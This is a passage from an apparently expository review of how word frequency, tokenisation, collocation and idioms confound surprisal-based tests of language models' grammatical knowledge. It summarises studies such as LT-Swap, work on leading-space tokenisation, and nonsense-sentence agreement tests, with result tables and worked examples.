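*FreqBLiMP* estimates frequency from general English, since the exact training text of most large models is unavailable. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing 16 small models from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on 10 million or 100 million words. All of their training text was public, so the researchers could count how often each test word appeared in it. The most frequent group contains words that appeared at least 512 times, and the rarest contains forms that never appeared, although another form of the same word did.

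The benchmark, LT-Swap, uses sets of four sentences. Two are correct, such as "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze", and swapping their nouns produces two incorrect ones. A model's general preference for the more common noun helps it in one comparison and hurts it in the other, so that preference alone cannot raise its score. LT-Swap has three tests. WordSwap exchanges unrelated words, as in "The boat is sleeping on the mat", InflectionSwap exchanges forms of one word, as in "He couldn't sleeping last night", and AgreementSwap breaks agreement. The table shows how many points accuracy fell between the most frequent and the rarest words.

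| Test | Models trained on 10 million words | Models trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| WordSwap (meaning) | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| InflectionSwap (form of the word) | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| AgreementSwap (agreement) | 12.6 | 7.9 |

As in White and Arase's result, rarity hurts agreement least and knowledge of individual words most. The losses are much larger than theirs, probably because the BabyLM models saw the rare words far fewer times in training. A model trained on a trillion words would meet even the rarest XTail words about 16,000 times, whereas the BabyLM models met some test words once or not at all. Accuracy on words that had appeared only once was still well above chance.

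Algayres and colleagues also tried ordinary pairs instead of balanced sets of four. With pairs, the correlation between word frequency and agreement accuracy dropped from 0.90 to −0.18 among the models trained on 10 million words. Differences in frequency between the two words in a pair were apparently large enough to hide the effect of rarity on agreement.

### When surprisal is mostly frequency

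When surprisal correlates with a human judgment, word frequency may explain most of the correlation. Momen and Zarrieß (2026) tested this for ratings of metaphor novelty in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*. Their data contain 15,155 words used metaphorically, such as "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced", each with a novelty score from human raters. They compared these scores with surprisal from the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and with each word's negative log frequency, the first term of the identity above.

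Frequency in general English correlated with novelty at 0.66, and frequency in Pythia's own training data at 0.63. Surprisal from the fully trained 70-million-parameter model correlated at only 0.45, and larger models did worse. Across 154 saved versions of the smallest model from different stages of training, surprisal predicted novelty best after only 128 training steps, with a correlation of 0.62. Its surprisal then correlated with frequency in the training data at 0.95, so the model had learned little more than how common each word was. As training continued, the correlation with frequency fell to about 0.60, and surprisal became a worse predictor of novelty.

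Momen and Zarrieß conclude that a strong correlation between surprisal and human ratings may be due more to frequency than to predictability in context. Their study compares separate correlations, so it doesn't establish whether surprisal helps predict the ratings once frequency is known. The same caution applies to acceptability ratings, because people may also rate a sentence lower when it contains unfamiliar words.

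Earlier work found that word frequency affects reading times even after allowing for surprisal. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, found the same for the probabilities of two-word and three-word sequences. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, compared models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They found that surprisal correlated best with reading times in the models whose predictions were closest to simple statistics about sequences of one, two or three words. This would help to explain why larger and better-trained models often predict reading times less well. Michaelov and Levy also cite a 2024 proposal by Byung-Doh Oh, Shisen Yue and William Schuler that large models predict rare words more easily than people do, so the models' surprisal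 underestimates how long people spend on those words.

Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, found that surprisal predicted how long 45 Chilean adults looked at Spanish words, even after allowing for word frequency and length. But it added almost nothing to them in predicting the age at which children learn 225 Spanish nouns.

### Rare words and their pieces

A tokeniser divides text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of character sequences that often occur together. Common words tend to have their own tokens, and rarer words are more likely to need several. Nair and Resnik (2023), in *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, give the example of "decomposition", which GPT-2's tokeniser splits into "dec", "om" and "position", although a linguist would divide it differently.

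The usual way to get a word's surprisal is to add up the surprisals of its pieces. If "dec" has 12 bits in some context, "om" has 4 bits after "dec", and "position" has 1 bit after both, the word has 17 bits. Splitting a word doesn't in principle make it more surprising, because an accurate model would give it the same 17 bits in total whether it was one token or three. In practice, a model may predict the pieces of a rare word poorly, and any score that divides by the number of tokens depends on how the word is split.

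White and Arase checked whether longer token sequences explained the lower accuracy on rare words. Their Head and XTail sentences average almost the same number of words (7.84 and 7.86), but the XTail sentences average 14.0 tokens and the Head sentences 9.7. When they compared only pairs of sentences with similar token counts, the average loss of accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. The matching discarded about two thirds of the pairs, so the 2.4 figure is not very precise, but the comparison gives no evidence that token length caused the decline.

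Nair and Resnik tested whether splitting words affects how well surprisal predicts reading times. They trained simple statistical models on the same text with three kinds of unit: whole words, GPT-2's tokens, and morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Overall, the three models predicted reading times about equally well, but GPT-2's tokeniser split only 5% of the words in the reading data, which left little room for a difference. Surprisal predicted reading times significantly worse for the words that GPT-2's tokeniser split, but not for words split into morphemes. Surprisal was also much higher for words of two tokens than for unsplit words, but about the same for words of two, three and four tokens. Some of that increase is probably due to rarity, since the tokeniser mostly splits uncommon words.

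The choice of units can also change how well a model handles grammar. Algayres and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on whole words, pieces of words and single characters. The character models did best on inflection and agreement, and their accuracy on these tests fell only slightly as words became rarer. The researchers suggest that a character model can use an ending such as "-s" or "-ed" even when it has rarely seen the rest of the word. On WordSwap, which tests meaning, the models with larger units generally did better.

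### Leading spaces

The tokenisers of GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and many other models attach the space between two words to the start of the second word, so "mat" in running text becomes " mat". The leading space shows where a word begins, but the token doesn't show whether the word has ended, because " mat" is also the first piece of "matron".

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) compares "matron" with "mat". "I was a matron in France" is much more sensible than "I was a mat in France". But the probability of "matron" is the probability of " mat" multiplied by the probability of "ron" after it, so it can never exceed the probability of " mat" alone. The usual method therefore makes "mat" look at least as probable as "matron" in every context. The probabilities of all possible words can then add up to more than 1.

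Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently found the same error and a similar correction. The correction multiplies the usual word probability by the chance that a new word (or the end of the text) follows, and divides it by the chance that a new word was due to start in the first place:

P(word | context) = P(tokens | context) × P(new word next | context + word) / P(new word next | context)

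Suppose that " mat" has a probability of 1/1,000 after "I was a", and that a new word always follows "a", "matron" and "in". Suppose also that " mat" is followed by "ron" 95% of the time and by a new word 5% of the time, and that " in" has a probability of 1/100 after " mat".

| Word | Usual surprisal (bits) | Corrected surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| matron | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| mat | 10.0 | 14.3 |
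| in (after "mat") | 6.6 | 2.3 |

The usual method assigns 4.3 bits to "in" that belong to "mat". The total for "mat in" is 16.6 bits with or without the correction, which only moves surprisal between neighbouring words. Over a whole sentence, the corrections cancel except for the chance that a word ends after the last token, so whole-sentence comparisons like those in BLiMP are almost unaffected.

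Scores for a critical region are more vulnerable to tokenisation effects. If a tokeniser splits "annoys" into " annoy" and "s", the usual method will never give "annoys" a higher probability than "annoy". It would therefore mark the model right for every plural subject and wrong for every singular one, whatever the model had learned about agreement. Tokenisers are more likely to split rare verbs, so this error could easily be mistaken for an effect of frequency on grammar.

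The correction has had modest effects on reading research so far. Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses with GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that corrected surprisal predicted reading times slightly better. The improvement was significant across all models together but for only a few individually, and the earlier conclusions did not change. Oh and Schuler found that the correction made predictions somewhat worse for Pythia models on two datasets. They suspect that the difference comes from how the two teams set up their statistical models. Other tokenisation mistakes can matter more. Portillo López recomputed the results of the Spanish study after finding several errors, the most important in tokenisation, and one of the conclusions changed.

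## Collocation: words that habitually occur together

A word's surprisal is its frequency term minus its PMI with the context, and much of that PMI comes from particular neighbouring words. A collocation is a combination of words that occurs more often than their separate frequencies predict. *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (Manning and Schütze, 1999) describes collocations as conventional ways of saying things. English speakers say "broad daylight" but not "bright daylight", and no rule of grammar explains why. Idioms are an extreme case because their meaning has also drifted from the literal meaning of their words.

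### Measuring collocation with PMI

Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed PMI as a tool for finding word associations in large collections of text. For two words x and y,

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

The denominator in PMI is the probability that the two words would occur together if they were scattered at random. In 44.3 million words of news-agency text from 1988, "set" occurred 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times, so they would be expected to occur together about 6 times by chance. They occurred together 463 times, about 76 times as often, which gives a PMI of 6.2 bits. "Set about" occurred 16 times against about 24 expected, for a PMI of −0.6. Church and Hanks counted "off" anywhere in the four words after "set", and they note that correcting for this would subtract 2 bits from every score.

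PMI is the same whichever word one starts from, but surprisal depends on which word is predicted from the other. Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, complains that most measures treat collocations as symmetric when many are not. In Manning and Schütze's counts from 14.3 million words of the *New York Times*, "unsalted" occurred 24 times, "butter" 320 times and "unsalted butter" 20 times, for a PMI of 15.2 bits. "Butter" follows "unsalted" 20 times out of 24, so its surprisal there is only 0.3 bits. But only one "butter" in 16 has "unsalted" before it, so the surprisal of "unsalted" predicted backwards from "butter" is 4 bits.

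PMI estimated from counts also favours rare pairs. If two words occur only together, their PMI equals −log P(y), which grows as the words get rarer. In the same newspaper text, "Schwartz eschews" occurred once, presumably by accident, with a PMI of 14.5 bits, almost as high as that of "unsalted butter". Church and Hanks therefore ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, though Manning and Schütze argue that a cut-off only reduces the problem. The bias may affect SLOR too, since SLOR is in effect an average PMI per word.

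### Unusual but correct, familiar but wrong

The linguist Michael Halliday's example of a collocation is "strong tea", which English speakers say rather than "powerful tea". Both phrases are grammatical, since each puts an adjective before a noun. "Powerful" is also more common than the median word in BLiMP, occurring 932 times in the newspaper text, a Zipf value of about 4.8. In a web search in 1998, Manning and Schütze found 799 examples of "strong tea" and 17 of "powerful tea", and most of the 17 were in papers about collocation.

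If a model's probabilities followed those web counts, "Tim drinks powerful tea" would have about 5.6 bits more surprisal than "Tim drinks strong tea". Some of that gap exists because "strong" is the more common adjective, but most of it comes from the combination with "tea". The agreement error in the invented sentences about cats added 5 bits. If an agreement error added the same amount here, the ungrammatical "Tim drink strong tea" would be less surprising than the grammatical "Tim drinks powerful tea".

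A familiar sequence can also lower the surprisal of a grammatical error. In "The sound of the bells ring through the village", the verb should be "rings", because its subject is "sound". But "bells ring" is a common sequence. If the preceding "bells" makes "ring" 6 bits less surprising relative to "rings", while the agreement error adds 5 bits, the ungrammatical sentence is 1 bit less surprising than the correct one.

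Collocation can also make a model look better at grammar than it is. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose the right verb because dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and introduces a test designed to rule that strategy out.

### Agreement in nonsense sentences

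Gulordava and colleagues took sentences from grammatically annotated collections in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, each with two words that had to agree in number and at least three words between them. They then made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. Function words stayed in place, so "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passed if it gave the correct form of the second agreeing word ("finds") a higher probability than the incorrect one ("find").

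Their main model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads one word at a time and was standard before transformers. They compared it with a rule that always picks the more frequent form, and with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of sequences of up to five words. The table gives accuracy on the original sentences, then on the nonsense ones.

| Model | Italian (%) | English (%) | Hebrew (%) | Russian (%) |
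|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent form | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| 5-gram | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

The 5-gram model did no better than the frequency rule on nonsense, so counting short sequences was not enough to pass. The LSTM lost between 7 and 14 points, which suggests that meaning and collocation had helped it somewhat but that it did not depend on them. Italian speakers who took the same test also did worse on nonsense, falling from 94.5% to 88.4%, so a moderate loss doesn't imply a lack of grammatical knowledge. The English result is the weakest of the four because it rests on only 41 original sentences and two constructions, and it averages a fall from 90% to 69% in one construction with a rise from 68% to 83% in the other. The researchers attribute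 the low score on the original sentences of the second construction to ambiguous phrases such as "if you have any questions or need", where "need" could be a noun.

BERT, a transformer that predicts a masked word from the words on both sides, did less well in a later test. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) filled nine sentence templates from Marvin and Linzen with random words, producing sentences like "The gift in the origins reflects". They gave any noun between the subject and the verb the opposite number to the subject. BERT remained accurate on most templates without such a noun, but its accuracy fell close to the 50% chance level on those with one, although it had done well on the same templates with sensible vocabulary.

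Lasri and colleagues tested which words BERT relied on by replacing the words in one position at a time in natural sentences from Wikipedia. In the templates with an intervening noun, replacing the verb or the words just before it hurt BERT's performance most, while replacing the subject had little effect. This counts against the view that BERT applied a general rule, since only the subject determines the verb's form. However, some test items look faulty. The nine sample sentences in the paper's appendix include "The bombings that the tune picks flows", which the paper marks as correct, and one containing "the cage examine". Both come from templates on which BERT did badly, so faulty items may explain part of the drop in performance there. Lasri and colleagues also did not test people on their sentences.

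Researchers still use this approach on newer models. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on ordinary grammatical rules, which depend on sentence structure, and on artificial rules that depend on word position. The models did better on the ordinary rules, and with made-up words this advantage was much smaller but remained in every model. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the approach for whole documents, in which a program shuffles content words among positions with the same detailed grammatical label.

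### Agreement with many different verbs

Nonsense sentences remove collocation by making every word combination unusual. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman et al., 2021) instead keeps sensible sentence beginnings and varies only the verb. Earlier tests used a handful of hand-picked verbs, so a model could score well on those and still get most others wrong.

Newman and colleagues compiled 3,562 verbs and kept those whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, which left between 980 and 1,265 depending on the model. They then calculated two scores. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the incorrect one. The model-weighted score is the share of probability that falls on correct forms:

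Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

Suppose the only possible verbs after "The keys to the cabinet" are "be" and "exist", and a model makes "are" more probable than "is" but "exists" more probable than "exist". A standard test that tries only "be" scores the model 1. The equally weighted score, which counts both verbs the same, is 0.5. If "are" and "exist" together receive 70% of the probability, the model-weighted score is 0.7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

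| Position of the verb | Standard test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the subject | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Inside a clause like "the girls play" in "The boy knows the girls play" | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The equally weighted score was almost always below the standard one in all four models tested. Scores fell by up to 40% on the verbs to which a model gave the lowest probability in the sentence. Some of GPT-2's apparent errors were grammatical, because "experience" can be a noun after "The officer", as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". This explanation is much weaker after a prepositional phrase, where the score still fell from 0.96 to 0.76.

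These models were better at agreement when the verb suited its context. This doesn't isolate the effect of collocation, since a verb can be unlikely in a context just because it is rare overall. Rare words did not hurt agreement in White and Arase's newer models, so the weakness found in 2021 may be partly due to the models of the time. However, White and Arase didn't vary collocation separately. Larger verb lists have since become common. For example, *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of the internal mechanisms of language models, scores agreement over about 1,100 verb pairs.

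### How far word sequences go

A 5-gram model is a useful check on any set of minimal pairs, because wherever it succeeds, a model can choose correctly without tracking a relation across more than a few words. Michaelov and Arnett (2025) point out in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* that such a model scores well above chance on several BLiMP paradigms. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual collection of minimal pairs for words like "any" and "ever", 5-gram models chose correctly in 63.2% of pairs, but results varied by language. Turkish expresses negation inside the verb, where a model that counts whole words has trouble detecting it. In Persian the 5-gram model did worse than chance, while neural models had less difficulty, so they were presumably using something other than short sequences.

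Michaelov and Arnett also tracked how small Pythia models learned subject-verb agreement. Early in training, the models favoured the more frequent form of a verb, choosing "is" over "are" and "admire" over "admires" regardless of the subject. They then began matching the verb to the noun before it, which improved accuracy on simple sentences but reduced it on some sentences where that noun differed in number from the subject. Later, accuracy improved on all types of sentence. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, which hid these changes. The researchers suggest that, because verbs are usually close to their subjects, relying on short sequences may sometimes be how models produce grammatical text rather than a flaw in the test.

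Collocation may even help a model learn subject-verb agreement. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sentences such as "the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so the sentences were consistent with the verb agreeing with either its subject or the nearest noun. The only clue was that each verb occurred more often with some subjects than with others. Hobbs and McCoy varied how uneven these preferences were by changing α, where the probability of a verb's r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α.

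The models learned to agree with the subject, even in combinations they had never seen, when α was about 1.4. At that value, a verb's second most common subject appears about 38% as often as its most common one. When α was much lower, verbs' preferences for particular subjects were too weak to identify the subject, and when it was much higher, the models saw too little variety to generalise. Hobbs and McCoy found preliminary evidence that speech to children falls in the useful range. The language they used to train the models had only 40 nouns and 40 verbs, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not that large models rely on it. Still, a model can be sensitive to collocation and also have learned a general rule.

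### Verbs and the clauses they take

An unusual choice of clause after a verb is harder to classify than "powerful tea", which breaks a habit, or "Tim drink", which breaks a rule. The linguist Jane Grimshaw contrasted "John wondered who Bill saw" and "John thought that Bill saw someone", which are fine, with "John wondered that Bill saw someone" and "John thought who Bill saw", which she marked as ungrammatical. If "wondered that" is rare in a model's training data, the model will give "that" a high surprisal after "wondered", whether a rule excludes the combination or people just seldom use it.

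If these restrictions were merely habits, counts of how often each verb occurs with each type of clause should predict which combinations people accept. White and Rawlins (2020) tested this in *Frequency, acceptability, and selection* with 1,000 verbs in 50 sentence patterns. They gave the sentences as little content as possible, as in "Someone thought that something happened", to keep plausibility from affecting the ratings. Five people rated each of the 50,000 sentences on a seven-point scale. White and Rawlins then tried to predict the ratings from counts in more than 900 million words of text, adjusted in four ways, including the PMI between verb and pattern.

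The counts explained less than a third of the variation in ratings at best, and PMI came a close second among the four methods. The errors were no larger for rare verbs, so poor estimates for those verbs did not cause the weak fit. White and Rawlins suggest that speakers can tell from a verb's meaning, or from other patterns it occurs in, that it is acceptable in a pattern they have hardly ever heard it in. A prediction based on BERT's internal representation of each sentence did far better, but the researchers had fitted it to human ratings. It therefore shows that BERT's internal representations contain useful information, but not that its surprisal would separate acceptable from unacceptable combinations.

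Invented words also help distinguish habit from rule, because speakers have no habits of using them. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child", and they extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same type. According to *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), models follow the restriction with familiar adjectives but do not extend it to invented ones. This suggests that they learned it word by word, although they may instead have failed to recognise the invented adjectives as the same type. They interpreted other invented words from context much as people do, so unfamiliar vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

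## Idioms and other fixed expressions

An idiom is a conventional expression whose meaning is not fully predictable from its parts. Knowing "kick" and "bucket", for example, does not help a learner work out that "kick the bucket" means "die", whereas anyone who knows "heavy" and "rain" can understand the collocation "heavy rain". Because its wording is largely fixed, an idiom can make one word almost certain and an equally grammatical alternative very unlikely.

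### Unusual meaning and strong association

Linguists disagree about which expressions count as idioms. Socolof, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Idioms*, avoided the question by measuring two properties separately. Conventionality is how close a word's meaning in a phrase is to its usual meaning. To estimate it for "boat" in "rock the boat", they averaged BERT's internal representations of "boat" in other sentences and measured how far the idiom's "boat" lay from that average. Contingency is how strongly the words of a phrase are associated, and it extends PMI to more than two words:

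contingency(rock, the, boat) = log [P(rock, the, boat) / (P(rock) · P(the) · P(boat))]

A second language model, XLNet, supplied these probabilities, taking the surrounding text into account. Crossing the two properties gives four types of phrase.

| | Words keep their usual meaning | Words have an unusual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong association | Collocations ("in and out") | Idioms ("raise hell") |
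| Weak association | Ordinary phrases ("eat peas") | New metaphors |

The researchers compared 207 expressions from published lists of idioms with phrases that had the same structure and shared one word. On average, the words in the listed expressions were further from their usual meanings (lower conventionality) and more strongly associated with each other (contingency 2.25 bits higher). Across all the phrases, however, conventionality and contingency were uncorrelated (r = −0.04). The words in "more or less" had their usual meanings but a strong association, while "cold feet" had an unusual meaning but a below-average association. Because surprisal depends on this association, it cannot reliably identify idioms, some of which are not especially predictable.

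### Surprisal from word to word

Socolof, O'Donnell and Wagner (2025), in *The Idiom Processing Advantage is Explained By Surprisal*, measured where in an idiom the words become predictable, using GPT-3 to calculate surprisal in sentences that each contained one of 17 verb-object idioms. For "Their policy on childcare has struck a chord with family voters", one comparison sentence kept the verb ("The army struck the town") and another kept the noun ("The pianist played a chord"), which should largely control for word frequency.

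| Word | In the idiom (bits) | In the literal phrase (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 6.47 | 5.93 |
| Noun | 2.94 | 6.28 |
| Both together | 9.41 | about 12 |

The verb was slightly more surprising in the idiom, perhaps because a policy cannot literally strike anything. The noun was 3.3 bits less surprising, so the two words together were less surprising in the idiom. In an experiment with 75 readers, surprisal also predicted reading times, while conventionality had no significant effect.

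Frequent literal phrases behave much like idioms. In *Are Frequent Phrases Directly Retrieved like Idioms?*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2023) compared each of 48 idioms, such as "kicked the habit", with a common literal phrase ("kicked the ball") and a rare one ("kicked the sister"). The table gives the median surprisal of the noun. The base of the logarithm is unclear, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

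| Model | Idiom | Common literal phrase | Rare literal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.36 | 6.43 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.41 | 4.46 | 8.00 |

The three larger versions of GPT-2 assigned significantly lower surprisal to idioms than to common literal phrases, but the difference was not significant for GPT-2 small. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues instead assigned lower surprisal to the common literal phrases. Ninety people read the nouns in idioms and common literal phrases at about the same speed, and read the nouns in the rare phrases more slowly. Familiarity therefore seems to matter more than figurative meaning. All three types of phrase are grammatical, so the large gap between common and rare phrases does not reflect a difference in grammaticality.

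Surprisal also falls over the course of many other conventional expressions. Alves, Bagdasarov and Teich (2025), in *Surprisal Dynamics for the Detection of Multi-Word Expressions in English*, fitted a line to the GPT-2 surprisals of the words in each of 5,044 expressions, including names, compounds and phrasal verbs. The line sloped downwards for 79.3% of them, compared with 51.4% of random word sequences of the same lengths. Many of the random sequences with a downward slope were like "people at", where a function word follows a content word and is easier to predict anyway.

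### Literal uses and changed words

A simple calculation shows what happens to "kick the bucket" when the context or the wording changes. Let q be the probability that a writer who has written "kicked the" is using the idiom, and assume that the idiom always ends in "bucket". Then

P(bucket) = q + (1 − q) · P(bucket | literal)

"Pail" can occur only in a literal use, so its probability is (1 − q) · P(pail | literal). The table applies these formulas to three contexts, using invented probabilities.

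| Context | q | P(bucket given literal) | P(pail given literal) | Surprisal of "bucket" (bits) | Surprisal of "pail" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/256 | 1/1,024 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| A long illness | 19/20 | 1/256 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 14.3 |
| Milking a cow | 1/100 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

After a description of a long illness, "bucket" is almost certain to follow "He kicked the", and "He kicked the pail" has about 14 bits more surprisal than "He kicked the bucket". As with "powerful tea", an ungrammatical sentence that keeps the usual wording, such as "He kick the bucket", could easily be less surprising than the grammatical "He kicked the pail".

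The idiom also makes literal uses of the same words less surprising. Without any context, "bucket" has a surprisal of 3 bits even if the writer means a real bucket, compared with 8 bits if the idiom did not exist. Alves and colleagues found a similar overlap in real sentences with 163 two-word expressions that can be figurative or literal. The second word had lower surprisal than the first in 88.1% of figurative uses and 82.6% of literal ones. Exceptions included "big cheese" and "big wig", the latter perhaps because people usually write it as one word.

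### Passives and flexibility

The passive of "kick the bucket" puts "bucket" before "kicked", so the opening of the idiom no longer helps to predict its end. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) introduces the passive drop, the log probability of a passive sentence minus that of its active version, to examine which English verbs allow the passive.

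The same measure could show how much of an idiom's passive drop comes from breaking up the idiom. Suppose, using invented figures, that "He kicked the ball" has a surprisal of 20 bits and "The ball was kicked by him" has 30, for a passive drop of −10. If "He kicked the bucket" has 16 bits and "The bucket was kicked by him" has 38, the drop is −22. The passive itself would then account for about 10 of the 22 bits, and the loss of the idiom for the other 12. A large drop can also have a grammatical cause, since verbs like "last" do not allow the passive, and the size of the drop does not distinguish the two causes.

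Some idioms keep their figurative meaning in the passive. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "The question was popped by him", which can still describe a marriage proposal, with "The bucket was kicked by him", which cannot describe a death. An idiom's syntactic flexibility is the range of such changes it allows. A long-standing hypothesis attributes this flexibility to decomposability, which *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing* (Libben and Titone, 2008) defines as how far an idiom's words contribute independently to its figurative meaning. "Question" in "pop the question" refers to the proposal, but "bucket" in "kick the bucket" refers to nothing in particular.

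Mi and colleagues tested the hypothesis with counts from a large collection of web text. They sorted each idiom's occurrences into five types: the basic form, the passive, the form with an added adverb, the form with an added adjective, and the form that turns the verb into a noun. They then measured flexibility as the entropy of the proportions pᵢ:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An idiom that always has the same form scores 0 bits. One that is passive 10% of the time and in its basic form the rest of the time scores 0.47 bits, and the maximum is 2.32 bits.

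For 90 idioms with human ratings of decomposability, the researchers found no significant relation between the ratings and flexibility. They also derived a measure of decomposability from BERT by hiding each word of an idiom in turn and recording how much this changed the sentence's similarity to a plain paraphrase. This measure had a correlation of −0.02 with flexibility among 284 verb-phrase idioms, the type the hypothesis most directly concerns. However, the flexibility counts show which forms people use, and White and Rawlins found that such counts poorly predict what people accept. The result is therefore stronger evidence about which variants will have high surprisal under a language model than about which ones speakers would reject.

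### Learning and misreading idioms

Mi and colleagues also studied how models' representations of idioms develop during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They compared the internal representation of a sentence containing an idiom with that of a paraphrase, using 100 saved versions each of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two open 7-billion-parameter models. This comparison reflects the idiom's meaning more than its form. They then estimated how the influence of three properties of the idiom changed during training.

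| Property | Interaction with training progress (standardised coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Decomposability | −0.0010 |
| Frequency in the training data | −0.0008 |
| Surprisal | −0.0007 |

Mi and colleagues take the negative coefficients as a sign that all three properties matter most early in training. They conclude that surprisal and decomposability explain idiom learning better than frequency does, but the table gives little support for ranking surprisal above frequency, since frequency has the slightly larger coefficient. All three effects are statistically significant but tiny. The decomposability scores come from BERT, which may represent idioms differently from the OLMo models.

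A model may misinterpret an idiom even when the idiom has low surprisal. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tried to predict such mistakes from the probabilities a model assigns to its input before it answers. In DICE, one of their tests, the model must decide whether a phrase is figurative or literal in a given sentence, and the phrase has the same form in both uses. The researchers recorded whether surprisal fell steadily through the phrase, how many times it spiked, and other measures, such as the model's uncertainty about the next word. They trained small classifiers on these measures to predict which questions the model would get wrong.

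The table shows F1 scores on DICE for one type of classifier, a small neural network. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of predicted errors that were real, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Log probability only | Measures over the whole sentence | Measures focused on the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 27.0 | 42.6 |
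| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

For the three larger models, the pattern of probabilities in and around the phrase predicted errors much better than overall log probability did, although the scores were still modest. The smallest model's high scores probably reflect how often it was wrong, since a classifier that always predicts an error does well when errors are common. These are errors of meaning, so an irregular surprisal pattern can accompany a misunderstanding of a grammatical sentence.

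### Expressions that break the rules

Some fixed expressions do not follow the general rules of English. "And" normally joins words or phrases of similar types, so nobody says "from and small", but "by and large" joins a preposition or adverb to an adjective. "By and large, the plan worked" is still acceptable, and if 90% of sentences that begin with "By and" continue with "large", the surprisal of "large" is only 0.15 bits. "The powers that be" uses "be" where the ordinary agreement rule requires "are". A model that has learned English well should give "be" a higher probability than "are" here, but a test that applied the agreement rule mechanically would count that as an error. This problem is unlikely to affect benchmarks like BLiMP, which build sentences from templates, but it could affect sentence pairs that a program creates by altering ordinary text.

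Fixed expressions may behave more like single words. *Cognitive Signatures of Multi-Word Expressions* (Alves, Bagdasarov and Teich, 2026) compared the last words of "due to", "out of" and "instead of" with the same words elsewhere. People tended to read these words faster at the end of a fixed expression, and GPT-2's surprisal also helped to predict whether a word was in that position. The reading evidence comes from only these three expressions.

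Whether "by and large" is grammatical depends on what a grammar contains. If it contains only general rules, the expression is ungrammatical, and its low surprisal is misleading. But a grammar can also include a list of exceptions. In 1969 the linguist Uriel Weinreich proposed that speakers have a list of idioms, each stored with its structure and meaning (recounted in Socolof et al., 2021). On that view "by and large" is grammatical because it is on the list, so its low surprisal is not misleading.

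Adding a list of fixed expressions to a grammar does not make surprising variants ungrammatical. The list adds expressions to the language without removing any that the rules already allow, so "He kicked the pail" is grammatical with or without it. "The bucket was kicked by him" is also grammatical as a statement about a bucket, but it does not convey that someone died. Mi and colleagues mark it with "#" to show that the idiomatic meaning is lost, whereas linguists usually mark an ungrammatical sentence with an asterisk. A model assigns the sentence a single probability that covers both meanings, so its surprisal cannot show whether the sentence is ungrammatical or has only lost its idiomatic meaning.

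## Ambiguous words and ambiguous sentence structure

A word is lexically ambiguous when it has several senses or belongs to several word classes. "Ruler" can mean a measuring stick or a monarch, and "man" is usually a noun but can also be a verb meaning "operate". A sentence is structurally ambiguous when its words can combine in more than one way. In "Janet charmed the executive of the assistant who decides almost everything", the person who decides may be the executive or the assistant, although each word keeps the same meaning. The two kinds of ambiguity often occur together, since a word that changes class usually changes the structure around it.

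### One probability for several readings

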